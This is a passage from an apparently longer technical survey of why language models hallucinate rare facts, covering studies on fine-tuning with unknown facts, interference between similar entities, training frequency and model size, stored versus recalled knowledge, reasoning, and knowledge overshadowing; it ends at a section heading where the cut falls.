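Direct evidence of leakage in language models comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples after the main training (pretraining). In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on factual questions. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right.

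The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at other questions. Over all the training runs, a simple formula described its accuracy on test questions well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ and $U$ are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer. If half the set is unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6 per cent, and learning the other half as well reduces it to 36.4 per cent. Accuracy fell much more in a model trained only on unknown facts. On the facts that model had known best before training, its accuracy dropped from 96 per cent at the best stopping point to 56 per cent at the end.

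Gekhman and colleagues thought that each unknown example rewards the model for answering without any basis, and that it learns to do the same on other questions. In support of this, they found that the model also got worse at types of question absent from the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made it worse at saying who founded an organisation. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

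### A million invented cities

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against two others. One is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones because the model is running out of room. The other is interference between overlapping vectors, as in the associative memory.

They first reproduced the earlier result in a 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 facts that it could already recall and 8,000 new ones, then tested it on other facts that it could recall before the training. Accuracy on these rose to 93 per cent while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

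They then invented cities to control the overlap. For one group, they cut the names of real places into tokens and recombined them, so Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena". For the other, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each invented city to a real country and taught the model these assignments with the same question, "Which country is X located in?" The number of invented cities ranged from a thousand to a million.

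The model learned every invented city in both groups. After it learned a million name-like cities, its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 points. With identifiers, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points, however many the model learned. Replacing the real countries with invented countries or random labels made little difference. Name-like cities still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points, and identifiers lowered it by about 4.

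To check whether the amount of overlap mattered, Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate groups by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each group was to real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 cities from each group.

| Type of invented name | Mean cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
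| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made only of real name pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by a lack of capacity, since a million identifiers should take up at least as much space as ten thousand names. Limited capacity could still have other effects. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory will accept many false statements as true if facts are sparse among plausible statements. That could happen even if new facts never displace old ones.

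A general habit of answering without knowledge also fits the results poorly, because training on either group of cities would reward it equally. But the habit could depend on similarity. A model that learns to guess a country for unfamiliar names may start guessing for real cities, while one that learns to guess for strings starting with "Loc_" may do so only for such strings. Interference and this kind of habit would produce much the same result in the experiment. The experiment also used only one type of question, so it doesn't explain why learning about locations damaged answers about founders in the earlier study. Interference and habit may both contribute.

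The wrong answers would help distinguish interference from a habit of guessing, which the loss of accuracy alone can't do. If Bergadena is in Greece and its vector is close to Milan's, interference should push the answer for Milan towards Greece in particular, while guessing should produce any common country.

### A formula for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with the same memory table that Nichani and colleagues used. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ adds a small table to $W$:

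$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^\top$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to the answers. For a real city $h$, this step changes the score of an answer $y$ by

$$\eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u}) \;\times\; (k_j \cdot k_h)$$

The last factor is the overlap between the new city and the real one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to it. After many new facts, the random part of these changes grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h$. With a rough statistical approximation, this gives the probability of forgetting:

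$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

The function $g$ falls as its input rises, and $m_h$ is the margin by which the correct answer led its closest rival before fine-tuning. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their overlap and the learning rate, and decrease with the margin and the number of dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which of two conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much each will cause.

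The formula gets the order of the four groups in the table right, but it gets one comparison backwards if the reported cosines are used unadjusted. A million identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like cities can't give more than 10,000, even if every cosine were 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but the measured damage is at most 4 points from the identifiers and 10.3 from the cities. A likely reason is that the vectors of trained models share a common direction, which inflates every cosine. Measuring overlap from that baseline could bring the identifiers close to zero and correct the order.

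The evidence fits the prediction about margins better. During ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had answered correctly only some of the time, compared with 13 points on facts it had always got right. The most weakly known facts did not follow this pattern. The model had never given their correct answers as its first choice in the initial test, and its accuracy on them was about 15 to 17 per cent at the start of fine-tuning. Learning new facts left it at about 14 per cent, while training only on well-known facts reduced it to 4 or 5. Interference from new facts can't explain the larger drop, because that training included no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make hard ones less accessible.

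The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they moved in the experiment. In a middle layer, the vectors of real entities drifted by about 5 per cent (measured as 1 minus the cosine) when the model learned identifiers, and by about 11 per cent when it learned name-like cities. On average, the real entities also moved away from the invented ones. Training appears to have pushed the real cities aside while making room for the new ones, so it is too simple to say that Milan gradually turned into Bergadena.

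### Keeping old answers in place

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a remedy. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a copy. They then train it on the new facts, with a penalty for output probabilities that move away from the saved copy's. With the real facts of their first experiment, this cut the loss from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts, compared with 95 per cent without the penalty.

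Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. The best weight-constraining method ended with 83 per cent accuracy on old facts, compared with 91 per cent for self-distillation and 78 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with the associative-memory account, because a limit on total weight change protects all facts alike, whether or not a new fact overlaps them.

In a further test with 10,000 name-like cities, applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probability at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not. Preventing forgetting therefore depends on preserving the relative probabilities of the most likely tokens. This is consistent with interference between competing answers but doesn't prove it, since holding those probabilities in place would also stop a new guessing habit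 from changing them.

Self-distillation also worked in two larger models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced losses of 11 to 12 points to 2 or 3. On a set of ordinary instructions, in which facts appear only incidentally, it cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. A developer who doesn't need the model to learn new facts can use a simpler method and update only the attention layers. This taught Qwen the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and left its accuracy on old facts at 93 per cent.

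### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All of these experiments concern facts that a model knew and then lost. Kaplan and colleagues distinguish this from errors that arise because pretraining never taught the fact properly, which is the more likely problem with an obscure person's dissertation. Pretraining also differs from fine-tuning because it mixes facts of all kinds over a very long period, so the text may mention Milan again soon after training on another city has disturbed what the model stored about it. The model also has time to move the vectors of similar subjects apart. Fine-tuning on a million invented cities gives it far less chance to repair the damage.

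The experiments show that a language model's facts can interfere, and that new names resembling old ones do more harm than names that don't. They don't show that the same interference keeps rare facts from being learned in the first place. The worked example assumed its strength of 0.2, and the hallucination stage shows that a weakly learned fact can go wrong without any overlap. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) instead relates a model's recall to its size and to how often a topic appears in the training text.

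## How often a fact appears in training and how well it is recalled

If training stores rare facts weakly, models should get them wrong more often. Testing this requires counting how often the training text states a fact, and the text is far too long to read. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over five collections of training text. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born.

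The number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer is only a rough measure of how often a fact appears. In a sample of 300 such documents, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. Accuracy also rose with simpler counts of documents that mention only the subject or only the answer. But among pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, the simpler counts did not predict accuracy. Apparently the training documents have to contain the fact itself, so many documents about Dante don't help if hardly any of them mention Florence.

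Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. In a comparison by Kandpal and colleagues, people who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test whether frequent mention causes recall, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the training text, and retrained a model with 4.8 billion weights from scratch. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that previously had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that previously had few, because the original model mostly got them wrong too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequent mention causes recall, but it can't show how much a handful of mentions contributes.

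### Popularity as a substitute for counting

Most leading developers don't publish their training text, so later work often uses a subject's popularity to estimate how often it appears there. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from 16 types of fact in the public database Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, two GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights got 15 and 16 per cent right, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 got 19 per cent. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects.

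Even these low scores probably include some lucky guesses. The models often gave the most common answer for a type of question, such as "red" when asked for a colour. When asked for a subject's country, they did about as well on obscure subjects as on popular ones, probably because they could often guess the country from the name.

Kandpal and colleagues were slightly more optimistic about increasing model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. But by extending that trend, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take a model with more than a quintillion weights (their introduction says a quadrillion). Both teams thought letting models look facts up was more promising.

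The best models now recall far more. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages of the kind that quality filters remove from training data. Each question has at least two documented answers that conflict. The strongest models gave none of these answers, or added a wrong one, on only 2 to 3 per cent of the questions. They gave all the answers about half the time, and did so more often when more documents supported the less common answer. However, pages that filters reject aren't necessarily about obscure subjects, and one question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth.

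The popularity of a subject still affects what recent models say about it, but not always how often they are wrong. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports tests of models' knowledge of 600 entities, including people and places, grouped by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 24 per cent of the expected facts about the least popular group and 39 per cent of those about the most popular. About three quarters of its statements about the least popular group were correct, and the share was only slightly higher for the most popular. For less popular entities, then, GPT-5.4 mostly left out more facts rather than getting a larger share of its statements wrong. DeepSeek V3.2, however, was less accurate about less popular entities, with 51 per cent of its statements correct for the least popular group and 63 per cent for the most popular.

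### A formula for size and frequency

*Predictable Confabulations* combines model size and frequency in one equation. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references in total. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index of research, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with the records it found. A matching field raised the score, a conflicting one lowered it, and a missing one had no effect. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier would score 0.6. A language model then gave a second score for whether the reference suited the topic. Quality is the product of the two scores and runs from 0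 to 1.

The researchers fitted their formula to 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $P$ is the number of weights, apparently in billions, since the formula gives sensible values only in that unit. The formula is based on the idea that recall depends on how strong a fact's signal is compared with interference from other facts. The signal grows with the fact's frequency, and the interference shrinks with model size. The table gives the predicted quality in four cases.

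| Model size | Topic with 1.2 million works | Topic with 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Model size matters much more than frequency in this formula. Making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on a topic by well over a thousand. To reach a quality of 0.5, a model with 405 billion weights needs a topic with about 800 works, while one with 70 billion needs about 220,000. A model with 8 billion weights would need more than 200 million, far more than any topic in the study has.

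The researchers estimate that a model would need roughly 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the topic with 32 works. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. For that model, the formula predicts 0.91 on climate change, close to the measured 0.90, but 0.56 on the rural topic, where the model scored 0.43. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its weights for each token, and models of this kind tended to do worse than dense models of the same total size.

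Some of the lost quality comes from real but only partly relevant references rather than fabrication. With only 32 works to choose from, a model that lists real papers on school dropout in general loses points for relevance. This has little effect across all topics, because the formula fits almost as well when partly relevant references get full marks, but it could matter for the narrowest topics.

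The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and frequency adds 18. The citation counts of the papers that models recalled correctly are also evidence that frequency matters. These papers had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion. The larger model could recall papers that other authors mention less often.

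### From templates to real papers

Models make different kinds of errors as their quality rises. The weakest models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights produced 215 references, and the service could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These surnames look like default guesses.

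In the middle range, models often retrieve a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Of the references Llama produced with 8 billion weights, the service fully verified 30 per cent and could not verify 42 per cent at all. With 405 billion weights, it fully verified 72 per cent and could not verify 13 per cent at all. The rest were partly verified. A wrong journal on a real paper could have come from a neighbouring paper, but the score doesn't show where the error came from. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't distinguish a misremembered paper from a chance resemblance to a different one.

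Gains level off among the highest-scoring models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.85, so the limit may be above 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on the rarest of the 24 topics, but its quality did not rise with topic frequency across the full set, whereas the median correlation between quality and frequency for all 38 models was 0.55.

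The evidence is correlational. Newer models tend to have better training data as well as more weights, and models of equal size can score very differently. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 0.32, while Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 0.05. The number of works on a topic is also only a proxy for how often the training text mentions it, and it affects how many papers a model can choose from. A model asked to name ten papers on health can pick the most famous in all of medicine, but one asked for ten on bed nets for malaria has far fewer options. This difference may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

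The lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four authors checked the service against human judgements, leaving out Smith's ratings. Its results matched the reviewers' judgements 94 per cent of the time. In every disagreement, it had failed to confirm a paper that the reviewers considered real, so its mistakes make the models look worse than they are.

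### Rarity under controlled training

Researchers have to set frequency themselves during pretraining to separate its effect from the effects of whatever varies with it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using small artificial tasks instead of facts. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them as numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. They mixed examples into ordinary training text at chosen rates and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks.

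The spacing of the examples mattered as well as their number. The researchers kept the total fixed but supplied the examples in bunches, up to a hundred examples in every hundredth batch of text. Wider gaps led to more errors. Small models lost most of what they had learned by the time the next bunch arrived, while larger ones kept some of it and built on it.

Huang and colleagues traced the loss to interference. In a model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that the task used, with a cosine that varied widely around 0.10. In a model with 1 billion weights, the average cosine was practically zero. These results show that common material can prevent rare material from being learned, at least in small models, whereas the invented cities damaged facts a model already knew. Facts may behave differently from these tasks, because a model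 can work out a task's pattern from examples but has to memorise a fact such as the title of a dissertation.

### Stored but not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer about a rare fact may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it for that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

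The researchers tested storage, which they call encoding, by giving the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. One passage describes how three musicians formed the Scottish band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops just before the bassist's name. The model had to continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. They tested recall by leaving out the passage and asking four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two named the bassist and asked for the band.

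The model made eight attempts at each question. A fact counted as encoded if more than half the graded attempts were right on either storage test, and as known if more than half were right on each of the four questions. The researchers switched off reasoning for the storage tests so the model couldn't work out the answer in several steps.

The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

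| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model had encoded and could recall without reasoning, which is about 60 per cent for the least visited pages and 84 per cent for the most visited. If the model had encoded both groups equally well, the lower figure would rise only to about 63 per cent, so the difference in encoding explains about 3 of the 24 percentage points between them.

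Smaller models fail to store many facts. Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27-billion-weight model. As encoding improved, failures of recall made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Limited capacity therefore explains the errors of small models fairly well, but it explains much less about the errors of frontier models.

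The gap between encoding and recall may be smaller than it looks. A fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass four to count as known, and two of those four reverse the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact. GPT-5 recalled 83 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the original direction and 74 per cent when it was reversed. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. The passage also supplies about a hundred words of clues, from which a model could have inferred some answers, although Calderon and colleagues chose ones that were hard to guess.

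A bigger limitation is that every fact came from Wikipedia. Pan and colleagues point out that developers often sample Wikipedia repeatedly for training, so a fact from a page with few visitors can still appear many times. Page views can also fail to show that something is rare. *Think Before You Link* (2026) covers a different task, matching names to Wikipedia entries in several languages. On that task, performance dropped more sharply for entities with sparse Wikidata records and few language editions than page views would suggest.

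Even if Calderon and colleagues are right, interference remains a possible cause. The associative memory described earlier had also stored the obscure person's fact, but the neighbours' answers outscored it. A passage about such a person could change the internal vector enough to reduce the overlap, so that the correct answer scores highest. Calderon and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so their experiment can't confirm this. An unfamiliar question could also fail to bring out a stored fact for reasons unrelated to neighbours. The finding still weakens the idea that only a larger model can recover a rare fact.

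### What reasoning recovers

Many current models can write out intermediate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to do this, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. In the strongest models, it reduced recall failures to 11 or 12 per cent of all facts. Recall improved most for rare facts, as the table for Gemini 3 Pro shows.

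This is surprising, because a question such as where a band first played gives the model nothing to reason through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two sets of mostly simple factual questions. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and very long filler stopped helping. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation that doesn't depend on their meaning.

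However, filler never matched real reasoning when the researchers counted a question as correct if any of up to a hundred attempts was right. To see what the content of the reasoning added, they extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts improved accuracy far more than filler of similar length did.

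In one example, the model was asked who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without reasoning, it incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". After a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. After filler of the same length, it named the seventh king, apparently substituting him for the tenth.

Related facts can help a model find the right answer, even though overlap with them can also cause errors. A list of nine kings in order narrows down the tenth, whereas a general resemblance between kings doesn't. The related facts also have to be true. On the harder set of questions, 41 per cent of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Comparing different attempts at the same question reduced the gap but didn't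 remove it.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained models to reason better about what they know by rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Results improved by 9.9 per cent on TriviaQA but by only 0.6 per cent on SimpleQA, the source of the harder set that Gekhman and colleagues used. This improvement may not transfer well to facts that are harder to recall.

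Reasoning can also make recall worse. In *Predictable Confabulations*, reasoning raised the quality of references from Qwen3 with 8 billion weights from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.17 with 14 billion and from 0.29 to 0.21 with 32 billion. On the questions with conflicting answers, Pan and colleagues found that reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol give a complete set of answers on another 14 per cent of questions, but slightly hurt the two smallest Qwen3.5 models they compared. In some cases, the model's reasoning led it to treat one answer as the consensus and drop the other.

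*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. It covers 791,060 rare facts in Arabic and English and five open models with 8 to 120 billion weights. Each model failed to show knowledge of 67 to 93 per cent of the facts, depending on the language. The models produced up to twice as much reasoning about facts they didn't know, and at least 98.8 per cent of that reasoning preceded a wrong answer. This is compatible with the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, because reasoning recovers little that a model hasn't stored, and these smaller models have probably stored less.

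The five models also largely failed on the same facts. For any two models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75 to 91 per cent of the facts unknown to at least one, more than chance would produce given the sizes of the two sets. A likelier reason than accidental overlap, which should differ from one model to the next, is that the training text omits or rarely mentions these facts. Kandpal and colleagues had found that different collections of training text cover facts in similar proportions. When they ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the rankings from any two had a correlation of at least 0.87.

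## What wrong answers are made of and why they win

A model that can't recall a rare fact usually gives a wrong answer instead, and that answer is evidence of how the error arose. Few studies check whether the wrong answer belongs to a nearby training example. Most record something simpler, such as whether it is famous, and their results often fit more than one explanation.

### Confused names and swapped dates

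In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B on 2,000 questions based on Wikidata, with 500 each about dates, relations, quantities and places. Each model declined fewer than 3 per cent of them. The researchers sorted the wrong answers into four groups, which suggest different mechanisms.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Mechanism it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing related entities with similar names | 34% | Substitution from a similar entity |
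| Giving the wrong date, such as a death date for a birth date | 28% | Substitution from another fact about the same person |
| Giving the wrong number with the right unit | 24% | Averaging, recombination or a guess |
| Other, including values with no clear source | 14% | Possibly a default guess |

On these figures, up to 62 per cent of the errors look like substitutions. But when a model confuses two similar names, the one it gives may also be the more famous, so popularity could explain the error.

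The share of swapped dates is also surprisingly large. GPT-4o got 34 per cent of the English questions about dates wrong, compared with 32 per cent for relations, 17 for quantities and 13 for places. Questions about dates produced about 36 per cent of its errors in English. If the proportions were similar for Qwen and for other languages, more than three quarters of all wrong dates were swaps. Shen and colleagues define each group only by a brief example, so the swapped dates may include some unrelated to the person. Each group's share also depends on the mix of questions in the test.

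Some of the wrong numbers could be literal averages. To find out, researchers would have to compare each one with the correct numbers for similar subjects, and the breakdown includes no such comparison.

### Famous wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues tested whether wrong answers tend to be famous. They asked six older models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of a question and the answer.

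When ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) was wrong, it named something more popular than the right answer in roughly 40 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question. In 20 to 40 per cent of cases, its answer appeared with the subject in more articles than the right answer did. For the other five models, the ranges were 44 to 79 per cent and 5 to 47 per cent. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give familiar names when they lack the knowledge to answer.

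That conclusion needs a baseline, because a model that picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to the other questions would pick one more popular than the right answer about half the time. For films and songs, the wrong answer was more popular in 44 to 64 per cent of the other five models' errors, which is weak evidence that they favour famous answers. For birthplaces, the range was 69 to 79 per cent. ChatGPT's wrong answers show the same difference between types of question.

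| ChatGPT | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

When ChatGPT named the wrong director, that person was typically less popular than the right one, so fame can't be the main reason it chose those names. Its wrong birthplaces look much more like default guesses. It got 8,667 birthplaces wrong but named only about 1,150 different places, most of them well known. Some of this repetition is expected, because many real players come from the same cities and a longer list of answers contains more repeats.

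A rough calculation shows how large the effect of popularity could be. Suppose that some wrong answers always name a more popular city than the right one, and the rest are random picks that do so half the time. If 70 per cent of all wrong answers name a more popular city, about 40 per cent must be of the first kind. For the model with the highest rate, 79 per cent, that share would be nearly 60 per cent. Both estimates are probably too high, because the players whose birthplaces the models missed tended to come from less popular places, so even a random pick would often be more popular.

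The count of shared articles is a limited guide to whether a wrong answer came from a neighbour. It picks up errors in which the model confuses two facts about the same film, such as naming the producer instead of the director. But for the five other models, the typical wrong director or performer appeared with the film or song in one article or none. Such an answer could still come from a neighbour, because the director of a similar film may never appear in an article about this one. Ni and colleagues did not measure how similar the films are, so their data can't show how often this happens.

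### A common fact that hides a rarer one

Popularity and similarity can also work together. When researchers asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The words "machine learning" apparently determined the answer, and "African" had too little influence. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge overshadowing and study it in training data they designed.

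Their data contain pairs of groups of statements that share most of their words, $X$. In the first group, $m$ statements add different distinguishing words $x_a$, and all have the answer $Y_a$. In the second, $n$ statements add other words $x_b$ and have the answer $Y_b$. The first group is larger. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees $x_b$ but still answers $Y_a$, and the researchers measure it by

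$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

This is how often the model gives the common answer when it is wrong, relative to when it is right.

Zhang and colleagues varied the relative popularity $P = m/n$ from 2 to 100. They also varied the relative length $L$, which is the number of words in the whole prompt divided by the number of distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinguishing, so $L$ is 7. (One model answered "Kim Jong Un".) They drew all the words at random and trained models of many sizes from scratch. $R$ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of popularity:

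$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Under this log-linear law, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much overshadowing as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The same kind of formula described the effects of relative length and model size. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, since a rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted to random words to predict how often fine-tuned models would make such errors on ordinary-language tasks with invented facts. The predictions were off by 8 per cent on average, so if the true rate was 50 per cent, a typical prediction was 46 or 54 per cent.

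Relative length is a crude measure of overlap, because two prompts that differ in one word out of a hundred probably produce similar internal vectors. The experiments therefore show that errors increase with both similarity and the popularity of the competing answer. But they can't separate substitution from default guessing, because the popular answer follows many different distinguishing words and is therefore also the common answer to that type of question. A model that ignored the distinguishing word and learned only the proportions would give the popular answer 67 per cent of the time at 2:1 and 99 per cent of the time at 100:1.

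Zhang and colleagues argue that a more dominant fact can displace even one that isn't rare. A fact can therefore become harder to recall without becoming rarer, just because a similar fact becomes more common.

Larger models showed more overshadowing, but *Predictable Confabulations* found that larger models recall obscure references better. Both results could be true because $R$ counts only errors in which the model gives the popular answer, so it could rise even while the total number of errors fell.

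The researchers also tried a remedy that adds no knowledge to the model. Their program masks words in the prompt one at a time to find one that the model gives too little weight, then favours answers that this word makes more likely. On questions about time in the researchers' own test set, the program raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41 to 65 per cent. For the questions it corrected, the right answer must already have been among the model's candidates but ranked below a wrong one.

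### Words that trigger the wrong answer

In overshadowing, the wrong answer comes from the part of the prompt that two facts share. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend this to any set of words in the prompt, even if they aren't next to each other. They measure the association between a set of words $s$ and an output $o$ by

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ appears} \mid s \text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o \text{ appears})}$$

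If "Elton John" appeared in 1 per cent of all outputs but in 20 per cent of outputs to prompts containing certain words, the association would be $\log 20$, or about 3. If all the sets of words in a prompt act independently, the probability of an answer follows from adding up their associations:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_s \Psi(o, s)$$

If a wrong answer is as common overall as the right one, it therefore wins when the sum of its associations with the prompt is larger. The formula resembles the associative memory, in which every stored fact adds something to the score of its answer. The formula is only an approximation, because overlapping sets of words can't be fully independent, and Sun and colleagues offer it as an intuition rather than a proof.

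In one of their examples, a prompt described a successful singer born in New York and ended with "El". Elvis Crespo would have been a correct completion, but the open model Olmo-7B gave singers who were not born there. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, Elton John became more likely. He wrote songs for the film, so the added sentence makes him a worse answer, but it also contains words that often appear near his name.

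To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues keep some words from a prompt, fill in the rest at random and run the model on many of these variants. Words count as a trigger if they produce the same wrong answer in many contexts. This method identified the causes of errors better than standard methods, which score each word within a single prompt. The triggers matched associations in Olmo's training text, which is public. Sun and colleagues conclude that models fabricate when frequent but false associations outweigh the correct ones.

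When a fact is rare and nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with any answer, the sum is close to zero for every answer, and Sun and colleagues attribute the choice largely to chance. They assume that the competing answers are about equally common. If one is more common, the formula leaves only $\log P(o)$ to separate them, so the model usually gives that answer as a default guess. The same model can therefore make substitutions when a question contains strong triggers and default guesses when it contains none.

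### The best blind guess

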